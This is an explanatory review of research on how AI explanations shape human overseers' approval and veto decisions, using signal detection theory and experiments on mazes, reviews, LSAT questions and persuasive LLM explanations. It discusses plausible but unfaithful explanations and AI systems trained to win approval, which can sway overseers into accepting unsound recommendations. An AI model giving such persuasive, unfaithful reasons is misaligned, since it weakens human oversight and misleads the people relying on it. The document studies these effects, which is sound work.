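# How AI explanations affect the accuracy of human approval

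## The approval decision and how its accuracy is measured

Human oversight of an AI system often consists of an approval step, in which the system recommends an action and a person approves or blocks it. Many systems attach a reason to the recommendation, which is meant to help people approve more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad ones.

In an invented case from computer security, a defender AI, which detects and responds to network attacks, proposes at 2:40 in the morning to disconnect a company's file server from the network. It gives a two-sentence explanation: the server has sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address since midnight, and the account behind the transfer logged in from a country where the company has no staff. The analyst on duty has 30 seconds to press a stop button before the AI disconnects the server. The explanation fits a theft in progress, but it fits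 equally well with an employee starting a backup to a new provider while travelling abroad. If the transfer is a backup, disconnecting the server would make the company lose a morning's work for nothing.

The analyst is the overseer, the person who approves or vetoes what the AI proposes. The 30 seconds are the veto window, the time in which an overseer can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. The proposal to disconnect is the recommendation, and the two sentences are its explanation, which means anything an interface shows with a recommendation to say why the AI made it. A recommendation is sound if the overseer ought to approve it and unsound if the overseer ought to veto it. That depends on whether there is really a theft or a backup, not on how convincing the screen looks.

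The analyst's job would count as real-time oversight in the framework that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A real-time overseer watches a system as it works and halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. They argue that an overseer can do this only with enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act. The stop button gives the analyst control, but much of the understanding has to come from the explanation, within half a minute. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran laboratory experiments in which people sorted items with the help of an automatic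 classifier. They similarly concluded that when the machine is far more capable than the person, the person contributes little to the outcome, whatever role the rules assign.

In a veto window, unlike an ordinary yes-or-no question, doing nothing counts as approval. An analyst who read the two sentences and agreed with them therefore leaves the same record as one who didn't read them.

### What the AI can show with its recommendation

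The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers three forms of explanation. Highlights mark the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as two log entries shown in yellow on the analyst's screen. Software usually identifies these parts after the output is produced, for instance by deleting one piece of the input at a time and measuring how much the output changes. Highlighting individual items can hide how they work together. For example, a large transfer and a foreign login may each be ordinary but suspicious in combination. A written rationale is free text, like the two sentences about the file server. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a language model produces before its answer.

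Many interfaces also show a confidence figure, such as "94% likely to be an attack". This figure doesn't explain the prediction, but it can affect the approval decision, and experimenters often use it as a baseline for comparison with explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from earlier experiments on AI advice. In one of these, some participants saw a prediction with a confidence score, while others also saw highlights on the words that influenced the prediction.

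An explanation of any form can be plausible, faithful, both or neither. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. Suppose the defender AI flagged the file server because its software version resembles that of machines in past attacks, but then wrote two sentences about the transfer because reports of data theft usually mention one. Both sentences could be true, but an analyst who spent the 30 seconds confirming them would not have checked the AI's actual reason for the recommendation.

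Nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings of explanations measure only how plausible they are. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes that the reasons given for a reoffending score are the real ones. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and would rather ask how faithful a given one is.

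An unfaithful explanation can still help overseers judge answers correctly, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. Imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, because the sensible-looking ones would accompany the correct answers. A faithful explanation can also fail to help. An analyst who lacks the time or knowledge to see that an inference is bad gains nothing from a perfectly faithful account of it. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. The explainer's aim also matters. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*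 (2020) counts justification and persuasion among the ordinary uses of human explanation, and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

### Four outcomes and two measures

The analyst's decision has four possible outcomes. If the theft is real, letting the AI disconnect the server is a right approval, and stopping it is a wrong veto that allows data to keep flowing out. If the transfer is only a backup, stopping the AI is a right veto, and letting it disconnect the server is a wrong approval.

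The overseer's approval rates for sound and unsound recommendations are enough to summarize these four outcomes. The overseer either approves or vetoes each recommendation, so the veto rates add no information. A good overseer has a high approval rate for sound recommendations and a low one for unsound ones, but both rates also depend on how readily the overseer approves things in general.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians worked out in the 1950s, separates the two influences. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to study the oversight of AI. The theory supposes that each recommendation leaves the overseer with an impression of how good it looks, somewhere on a scale from bad to good. Sound recommendations look better on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups form overlapping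 bell curves. The overseer picks a cut-off and approves whatever looks better than that. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. In terms of approval rates:

d′ = z(approval rate for sound) − z(approval rate for unsound)

c = −½ × [z(approval rate for sound) + z(approval rate for unsound)]

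The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, a rate of 84% has a z of about 1, and a rate of 16% has a z of about −1. The same change in percentage points changes z more near 0% or 100%, so going from 80% to 90% raises z about as much as going from 50% to 67%. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell sound from unsound. A negative c means that the overseer generally leans towards approval, and a positive c means that they lean towards veto.

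Wixted's encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows how percentages mislead without this correction. Two people take a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones. The second says "old" to 98% of the old faces but also to half of the new ones, scoring only 74% overall. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they remember the faces equally well, and the second scores lower because they are more willing to say "old".

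An explanation could therefore change an overseer's decisions in two ways. It could move the curves apart, by making unsound recommendations look worse or sound ones look better, or it could lower the cut-off. An explanation that made all recommendations, sound or unsound, look better by the same amount would have the same effect on the two approval rates as a lower cut-off, so it would also appear as a change in c but not in d′.

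### A worked example

Suppose that without explanations an overseer approves 80% of sound recommendations and 50% of unsound ones. The z values are 0.84 and 0, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42. With explanations, the overseer approves 90% of sound recommendations and 67% of unsound ones, and the z values are 1.28 and 0.44. The d′ is still 0.84, so the overseer is no better at telling sound recommendations from unsound ones, but c has fallen to −0.86 because the overseer approves more of both.

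What this does to accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

| Per 100 recommendations | Right approvals | Wrong vetoes | Right vetoes | Wrong approvals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time, no explanations | 72 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 77% |
| AI right 90% of the time, explanations | 81 | 9 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 84% |
| AI right 50% of the time, no explanations | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 65% |
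| AI right 50% of the time, explanations | 45 | 5 | 16.5 | 33.5 | 61.5% |

When the AI is right nine times in ten, the explanations raise the overseer's accuracy by seven points. All of that gain comes from fewer wrong vetoes. Wrong approvals, the mistakes the overseer is there to prevent, rise by a third. The same explanations lower the same overseer's accuracy when the AI is right half the time. On these figures, explanations raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time.

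The seven-point gain is real, and it might help a company whose main problem is needless vetoes. But the company could get it without explanations, because an overseer who approved everything would score 90%, better than either of the first two rows. Douer and Meyer give the standard formula for the best cut-off, which depends on how common each kind of case is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer with a d′ of 0.84 does best by approving nearly 99% of the unsound recommendations, for an accuracy just above 90%. A company that judged its analysts on accuracy alone would therefore reward them for almost never vetoing.

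The claim that discrimination stayed the same depends on the theory's assumptions, particularly that the two bell curves are equally wide. The simple difference between the two approval rates shrank from 30 points to 23, so by that measure the overseer's discrimination got worse. Wixted replies that subtraction also relies on a theory, usually one in which people either recognise a thing or do not. Readers can calculate either measure from the two approval rates.

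*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the example. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Half of the participants also saw written explanations. Explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, confirming the team's preregistered prediction, but the team warns against interpreting this as better detection of errors.

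Applying the formulas to their averages gives a d′ of about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, while c moves from −0.39 to −0.49. Discrimination may have improved slightly, but the experiment could not establish this. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and only a quarter of the trials involved wrong advice. Both d′ values are very low, which is more informative than the difference between them. Participants who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 75%, about ten percentage points more than the group that received explanations.

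The criterion can also shift without a change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, some saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and others could explore the evidence with AI tools. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they reported a theme, and c was lowest, 0.34 below the unaided group, among those who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Here c measures readiness to report a theme, not readiness to approve advice. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no different.

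### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Much of the research describes the same mistakes in terms of reliance. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. In a veto window, these are wrong approvals and wrong vetoes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three definitions in use. In ten experiments, researchers considered only the final decision, and called reliance appropriate if the person followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. In another ten, they also used the person's answer from before the advice, and checked whether people switched when the AI was right and kept their answer when it was wrong. In the remaining two, they examined whether the AI's influence led people to better or worse decisions.

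Researchers record a first answer because a person may agree with the AI for reasons unrelated to its advice. If the analyst had already decided to take the server offline, the AI's proposal to do so changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore holds that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed to begin with. Leaving those cases out can greatly change how willing people appear to be to take advice. Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, across ten datasets, and found that people adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. That gives a c of about +0.6, a marked reluctance to take advice, whereas the car buyers, counted over all cases, leaned towards accepting it. The tasks also differed, so the way of counting may not explain the whole contrast, but values of c from the two kinds of study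 are not comparable. In a veto window, the overseer normally sees the recommendation before forming a view, so only the final decision can be counted.

Several common measures cannot show whether an explanation made reliance more appropriate. Accuracy is the most common, reported by 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. In the worked example, it rises or falls with the quality of the AI while the overseer's discrimination stays the same. The rate of agreement with the AI is even less informative, since it rises in both halves of the example, from 77% to 88% and from 65% to 78.5%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on which third of its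 recommendations they reject.

Ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people's approvals are accurate. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. They grew more confident, but their accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 49.8% to 48.8%. Raees and Papangelis add that a person may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

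A study of explanations has to report separate approval rates for sound and unsound recommendations, with and without the explanation. It also needs enough unsound recommendations to estimate the second rate reliably. Fifty recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time contain about five unsound ones, so a single decision changes that rate by about 20 percentage points. If an overseer stops all five, the approval rate is zero and its z-score is undefined. The usual remedy, which Wixted describes, is to count half an approval instead of none. The study needs sound recommendations too, because otherwise an overseer who vetoed everything would get a perfect score.

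## Theories of why an explanation helps or misleads

An overseer may use an explanation to check a recommendation, or may just feel better about approving it. Researchers have offered three main accounts of how explanations affect approval. According to the cost-benefit account, people check when checking seems worth the effort, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. According to the verifiability account, an explanation helps only if it lets the reader confirm that the recommendation is right. According to the reassurance account, people take the presence or fluency of a reason as a sign of the AI's competence, almost regardless of the reason's content.

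The accounts predict different effects from adding an explanation:

| Account | Approval of sound recommendations | Approval of unsound recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Unchanged or higher | Lower if the explanation makes checking much cheaper and mistakes matter to the overseer; otherwise unchanged |
| Verifiability | Higher if the reader can confirm the answer; otherwise unchanged or higher | Lower if the reader can see that the answer fails; otherwise unchanged or higher |
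| Reassurance | Higher | Higher |

Better checking would raise d′. Reassurance would lower c and leave d′ where it was, as in the worked example.

### The cost and benefit of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, took the cost-benefit account from behavioural economics. In their version, people can engage with a task, by solving it themselves or by checking the AI's answer, or they can accept the answer and save the effort. They weigh these options, often without noticing that they do. A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

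p × q × L > k

where p is the probability that the recommendation is unsound, q is the probability that a check would reveal this, L is the loss that a veto would prevent, and k is the cost of the check. A good explanation lowers k or raises q.

The team tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly about 80% of the time. Some workers also saw a highlighted line showing the AI's route. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Workers practised with feedback and then did the test mazes without it.

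Study 1 varied the difficulty of the mazes. Half of its 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the route. Without routes, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on small ones (10 by 10). Routes made no clear difference on either size, but they reduced overreliance on large mazes (50 by 50). Accuracy on the large mazes also rose, although the team had not planned that analysis. Since four in five suggestions were right, accuracy could rise only if any drop in the acceptance of right suggestions was less than a quarter of the drop for wrong ones. This suggests that routes helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones and did not just make them reject more suggestions.

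In Study 2, 170 new people saw the same routes, but in written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted on the maze. Written directions are harder to check because the reader has to trace each step. These people accepted more wrong suggestions on both medium and large mazes than the 170 who had seen highlighted routes, and did no better than people with no explanation.

Study 3 made mistakes easier to spot. On large mazes, 16 new participants saw routes that stopped at the first wall they crossed, and 15 saw routes that turned blue after that wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, and the result shows only that people reject answers they know to be wrong. If a real system could detect its own illegal steps, a person would not have to catch them.

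To vary the benefit of being right, Study 4 paid 114 people one cent per correct answer on half of their large mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. Highlighted routes again reduced overreliance.

Study 5 measured how much people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The team adjusted the lower offer after each choice. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted routes on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for highlighted routes than for written directions.

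The effects of large mazes and higher pay are good evidence that effort and reward matter. But the account is hard to refute if researchers can attribute any failure to an explanation that didn't save enough effort. The team had expected routes to help on medium mazes, and when they didn't, it suggested that those mazes were too easy. It had also begun two earlier experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, stopped them when no large effect appeared, and afterwards judged that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. Researchers could make the account easier to test by using prices, as in Study 5, to measure how much effort an explanation saves before they predict its effect on approvals.

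Few explanations save as much effort as a line showing the route through a maze. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few methods whose output takes much less work to check than doing the task itself.

### Whether the reader can confirm the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It compares a useful explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take very long to find but little time to check. On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. If an AI highlights a route through a maze, a person can confirm that the exit is right by checking that the route is open all the way, however the AI found it.

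Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from published experiments for cases where people with AI explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five comparisons, and people with explanations outperformed both in all five. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three cases so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. A stronger test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiment.

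A maze route is close to an ideal explanation. An open route proves that the exit is right, though a route through a wall doesn't prove it wrong, because another route to the same exit may exist. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing routes through walls only when the exit was wrong. Outside the laboratory, an overseer who rejects every recommendation that comes with a faulty reason will sometimes reject a correct recommendation. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze in which the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits. They suggest that a route to one exit wouldn't show whether the AI chose correctly, but the shortest routes to all three would.

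A legal argument is harder to verify. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that she may end her lease early, and cites a clause and a court ruling. She can read the clause and, with more effort, find the ruling. But another clause or a later ruling might defeat the argument, and the AI's explanation gives her little help in finding those. A lawyer would get more from the same argument. Fok and Weld draw on research into human groups, which found that people who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognise a correct solution. Answers to logic questions are easier to check because the question contains everything the reader needs, and explanations from language models have helped people with some of these questions.

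The analyst deciding about the file server has even less information. The explanation mentions 40 gigabytes of traffic, but the analyst can't see that traffic or tell whether the figure is right. The verifiability account therefore predicts no gain in d′ from the explanation's two sentences, however well written. A link to the traffic log would let the analyst confirm the transfer, but the transfer fits a backup as well as a theft, so the analyst could confirm every stated fact and still not know whether to disconnect the server. Learning who owns the receiving address would help more.

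On easy tasks, the verifiability and cost-benefit accounts can make different predictions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. An AI that was right on 14 of 19 biographies gave its answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that influenced that answer. The team counted a biography as hard if people working without AI disagreed about it. Highlights reduced agreement with wrong answers on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder, which is the reverse of the maze result.

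The results probably differ because the tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more work than a small one but still has a clear solution, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but leaves the reader unsure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure had nothing to check the AI's answer against. If so, highlights helped mainly where people needed the least help. The cost-benefit account explains this result less well, because highlights save little effort on a biography that anyone can classify at a glance.

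The evidence for the reversal is modest. It comes from only 14 biographies with wrong answers, and the effect of highlights on accuracy did not clearly vary with difficulty. The analysis also covered only wrong answers, so on easy biographies the highlights may have made people warier of the AI's right answers too.

### The reassuring effect of a reason

The reassurance account owes much to an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes how a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when her reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing. Psychologists call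 such empty reasons placebic, after the placebo pill. The empty reason worked only for small requests, which also fits the cost-benefit account, since a small favour is hardly worth scrutiny.

Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Four of ten people chose the salad when they saw real explanations, four of ten when they saw placebic ones, and none of ten when they saw no explanation. The two groups that saw explanations gave similar ratings of trust. With groups this small, chance could have produced the difference in choices. The placebic text also promised the best result from the recommended meal, so it was not quite empty. Choosing the salad was neither right nor wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations led people to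 approve more unsound advice.

In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. During practice, one group saw useful explanations, for example that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another saw placebic ones, for example that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run, and a third saw none. In a later test without help, answers were off by an average of 2.5 years in the useful group, 3.1 in the placebic group and 2.9 in the group that saw none. The useful and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI, but the placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice than the group that saw no explanations. The experiment measured learning, so it bears only indirectly on approval.

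Other results on placebic reasons are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite one experiment in which such reasons strongly increased agreement with an AI, and two in which they improved people's impressions of human decision-makers but not of machines.

Studies of trust ratings also disagree. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do (2025)* reports that every explanation format tested raised trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust (2019)*, explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, so an explanation apparently has to look sensible to reassure anyone. The most direct support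 for the account comes from approvals of right and wrong advice. For example, Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found that explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong.

Telling people why an automated aid might err can make them trust it more. In three studies, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err, which increased both trust and reliance.

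Reassurance was useful here when it kept people from abandoning a reliable aid. People can't tell from an explanation of why an aid errs in general whether it is wrong about a particular slide, so the simplest reading is that the explanation lowered c. It could still raise d′ if it helped people recognise the kind of slide the aid tends to get wrong.

### Deferring without checking

Critics of the research on overreliance object that accepting advice without checking it can be rational. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, and this choice is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the person could expect the AI to do better, rather than by the outcome of a single case.

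This objection supports the cost-benefit account. Suppose wrongly disconnecting the file server costs $2,000 and a check catches half of unsound recommendations. A check is then worth up to $100 if one recommendation in ten is unsound, but only up to $1, or about a minute of the analyst's time, if one in a thousand is. The workers in the first three maze studies had even less reason to check, because they received $4 however many mazes they got right.

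Rational deference also weakens some of the evidence for reassurance. People who agree more often with an AI that explains itself may reasonably be inferring that it is more likely to be right, if in their experience better systems tend to give reasons. That inference is only as reliable as their experience, and it becomes dangerous when developers have trained an AI to win approval.

An overseer may act rationally and still defeat the purpose of oversight. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a person who defers based only on past performance can never help the team do better than the AI. An analyst may also check less than the company would want, because the analyst does the checking while the company pays for a needless shutdown.

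### Observations that would separate the accounts

An experiment could separate these accounts by showing people the same sound and unsound recommendations with no explanation, an empty one, a persuasive one they can't check, or one they can check quickly. If people approved more of both the sound and the unsound recommendations with the empty explanation than with none, that would support the reassurance account. If higher pay for correct decisions then removed the increase, people had probably accepted the empty explanation because little was at stake, as the cost-benefit account predicts. The verifiability account predicts that higher pay would make people study the uncheckable explanation for longer without improving their d′. To test for rational deference, the experimenters could vary how often the AI is right and tell people how reliable it is. People who defer rationally should check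 more when the AI is less reliable, whatever the explanation.

The written directions in the maze studies come close to part of this test. They were hard to check, and people accepted no more wrong suggestions with them than with no explanation. That counts against the idea that explanations mislead by reassuring people, although directions like "left, left, up" are not very fluent or persuasive. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the pay only for people who saw highlighted routes or no explanation. Varying it for written directions too would have shown whether people will work through a laborious explanation when the stakes are high enough.

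## Experiments with members of the public

The most direct way to measure the effect of an explanation is to give everyone the same AI recommendations and show explanations only to a randomly chosen group. Researchers have mostly done this with online workers and students, using tasks that need no training, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

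*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) listed eight early results that seemed to favour explanations, because people decided more accurately with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In all eight, the AI alone was more accurate still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%, so people would have raised their accuracy merely by agreeing with it more often.

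The team therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some online workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and the AI was right on 65% of those. Each group had around 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlights, and for LSAT questions it was a short written argument. The team paid for each correct answer, and review readers earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

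On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% accurate when they also saw highlights explaining the answer. Explanations didn't reliably raise accuracy on book reviews or LSAT questions either. On reviews, highlights chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by software.

These averages combined two opposite changes. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A lower c would produce this pattern, although the team gave no significance tests for the split. On book reviews, however, the highlights raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and the team suggests that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.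 Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that an overseer often doesn't get.

Few people used the explanations to check the AI. Among review readers who mentioned using them, about 30% said the highlights helped them read faster, and 17% said they used them to check the AI's answer. On LSAT questions, where checking took more work, only 2% used them to check.

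The comparison group saw a confidence score, so the experiment measured what explanations add to an answer with a score, not to an answer alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, an AI's predictions, or predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help people, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

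Language models have since made it easy to add a fluent explanation to any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help, and whether they do more harm as they become more persuasive. The study recruited 320 people online. Half used a table of facts to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half judged whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw explanations that were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word so that people would read them. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

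Before collecting data, the team predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy and raise agreement with the AI. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four conditions. Agreement was higher with neutral explanations than with none (p = .03), and mildly persuasive explanations showed a similar but less certain increase. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase agreement further, and agreement seemed to fall back towards the level without explanations. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

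The other results come from analyses the team had not planned in advance. The most important one compared agreement with right and wrong predictions. Without explanations, people agreed noticeably more with right predictions than with wrong ones. With explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. This would explain why higher agreement with a fairly good AI didn't raise accuracy, but the team only charted this comparison and did not test it statistically. People also took much longer to answer after an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing began only once all the text had appeared. About 30% of people outscored the AI with no explanation or a neutral one, compared with about 23% with a persuasive one, but this difference could be due to chance.

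### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The strongest evidence that explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen and three colleagues. They ran three experiments with university students and paid them for each correct answer. In the first two, the students solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight candidates completed a grid with one shape missing.

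In the first experiment, 27 students answered puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. The AI's answer raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The explanation then raised their confidence by 0.2 on a five-point scale but didn't improve their accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. Students scored 33.7% both before and after the explanation on puzzles the AI got wrong, and their score fell from 64.8% to 62.0% on those it got right, a change well within chance.

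An exploratory analysis of the same data covered cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. Doubting their own answer therefore made students more likely to follow the AI, whether or not they had reason to think it was right.

The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students on ten puzzles each, with an AI that was wrong on four. Students working alone scored 24.6%. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no reliable differences among them. The team also measured recovery, meaning how often a student rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. The recovery rate was 16.2% in the group that saw written explanations and 37.5% in the group that saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences in recovery among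 the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

The groups in this experiment saw different recommendations. The written-explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the probability group saw answers from a specialised image network. The group that saw only answers got a mixture. The team kept the AI's accuracy at 60% by choosing puzzles for each group, so some groups may have had mistakes that were easier to notice. The low recovery with written explanations fits the idea that such explanations reassure people, but the choice of puzzles could also have caused it.

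The third experiment used ten LSAT questions, each with four possible answers, and took all of the AI's answers from ChatGPT-5. Again the AI was wrong on four of the ten, and each group had 20 students:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
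| Expert-written explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points, and the students who saw them were the only group to score above the AI's 60%. These students agreed with more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A greater tendency to agree (a lower c) can't explain the extra corrections. The students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

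Recovery is a stricter measure than a veto. A student who rejected one wrong answer and chose another had not recovered, but an overseer who did the same would still have stopped an unsound action. Students given ChatGPT-5's explanations therefore accepted at most 52.5% of wrong answers, so their d′ was at least 1.2. To match that d′ without explanations, students would have had to reject about 80% of the wrong answers, but they found the right alternative to only 27.5% of them. Explanations therefore probably improved discrimination, though the figures don't prove it.

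The groups were small, and each saw only four wrong answers. Recovery rose from 22 successes out of 80 to 38, all on the same four questions, so a single unusually clear explanation could account for much of the increase. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, so one may be a copying error. The gain in accuracy is large enough that it is probably real, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with more questions.

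The newer study's result probably differs from Bansal's LSAT result because its explanations covered every option. Bansal's team wrote an argument for the AI's answer and, for some groups, another for its second choice. The newer team asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options and how it related to the question. Readers could therefore compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for each of the other options, and might notice when another option had a stronger one.

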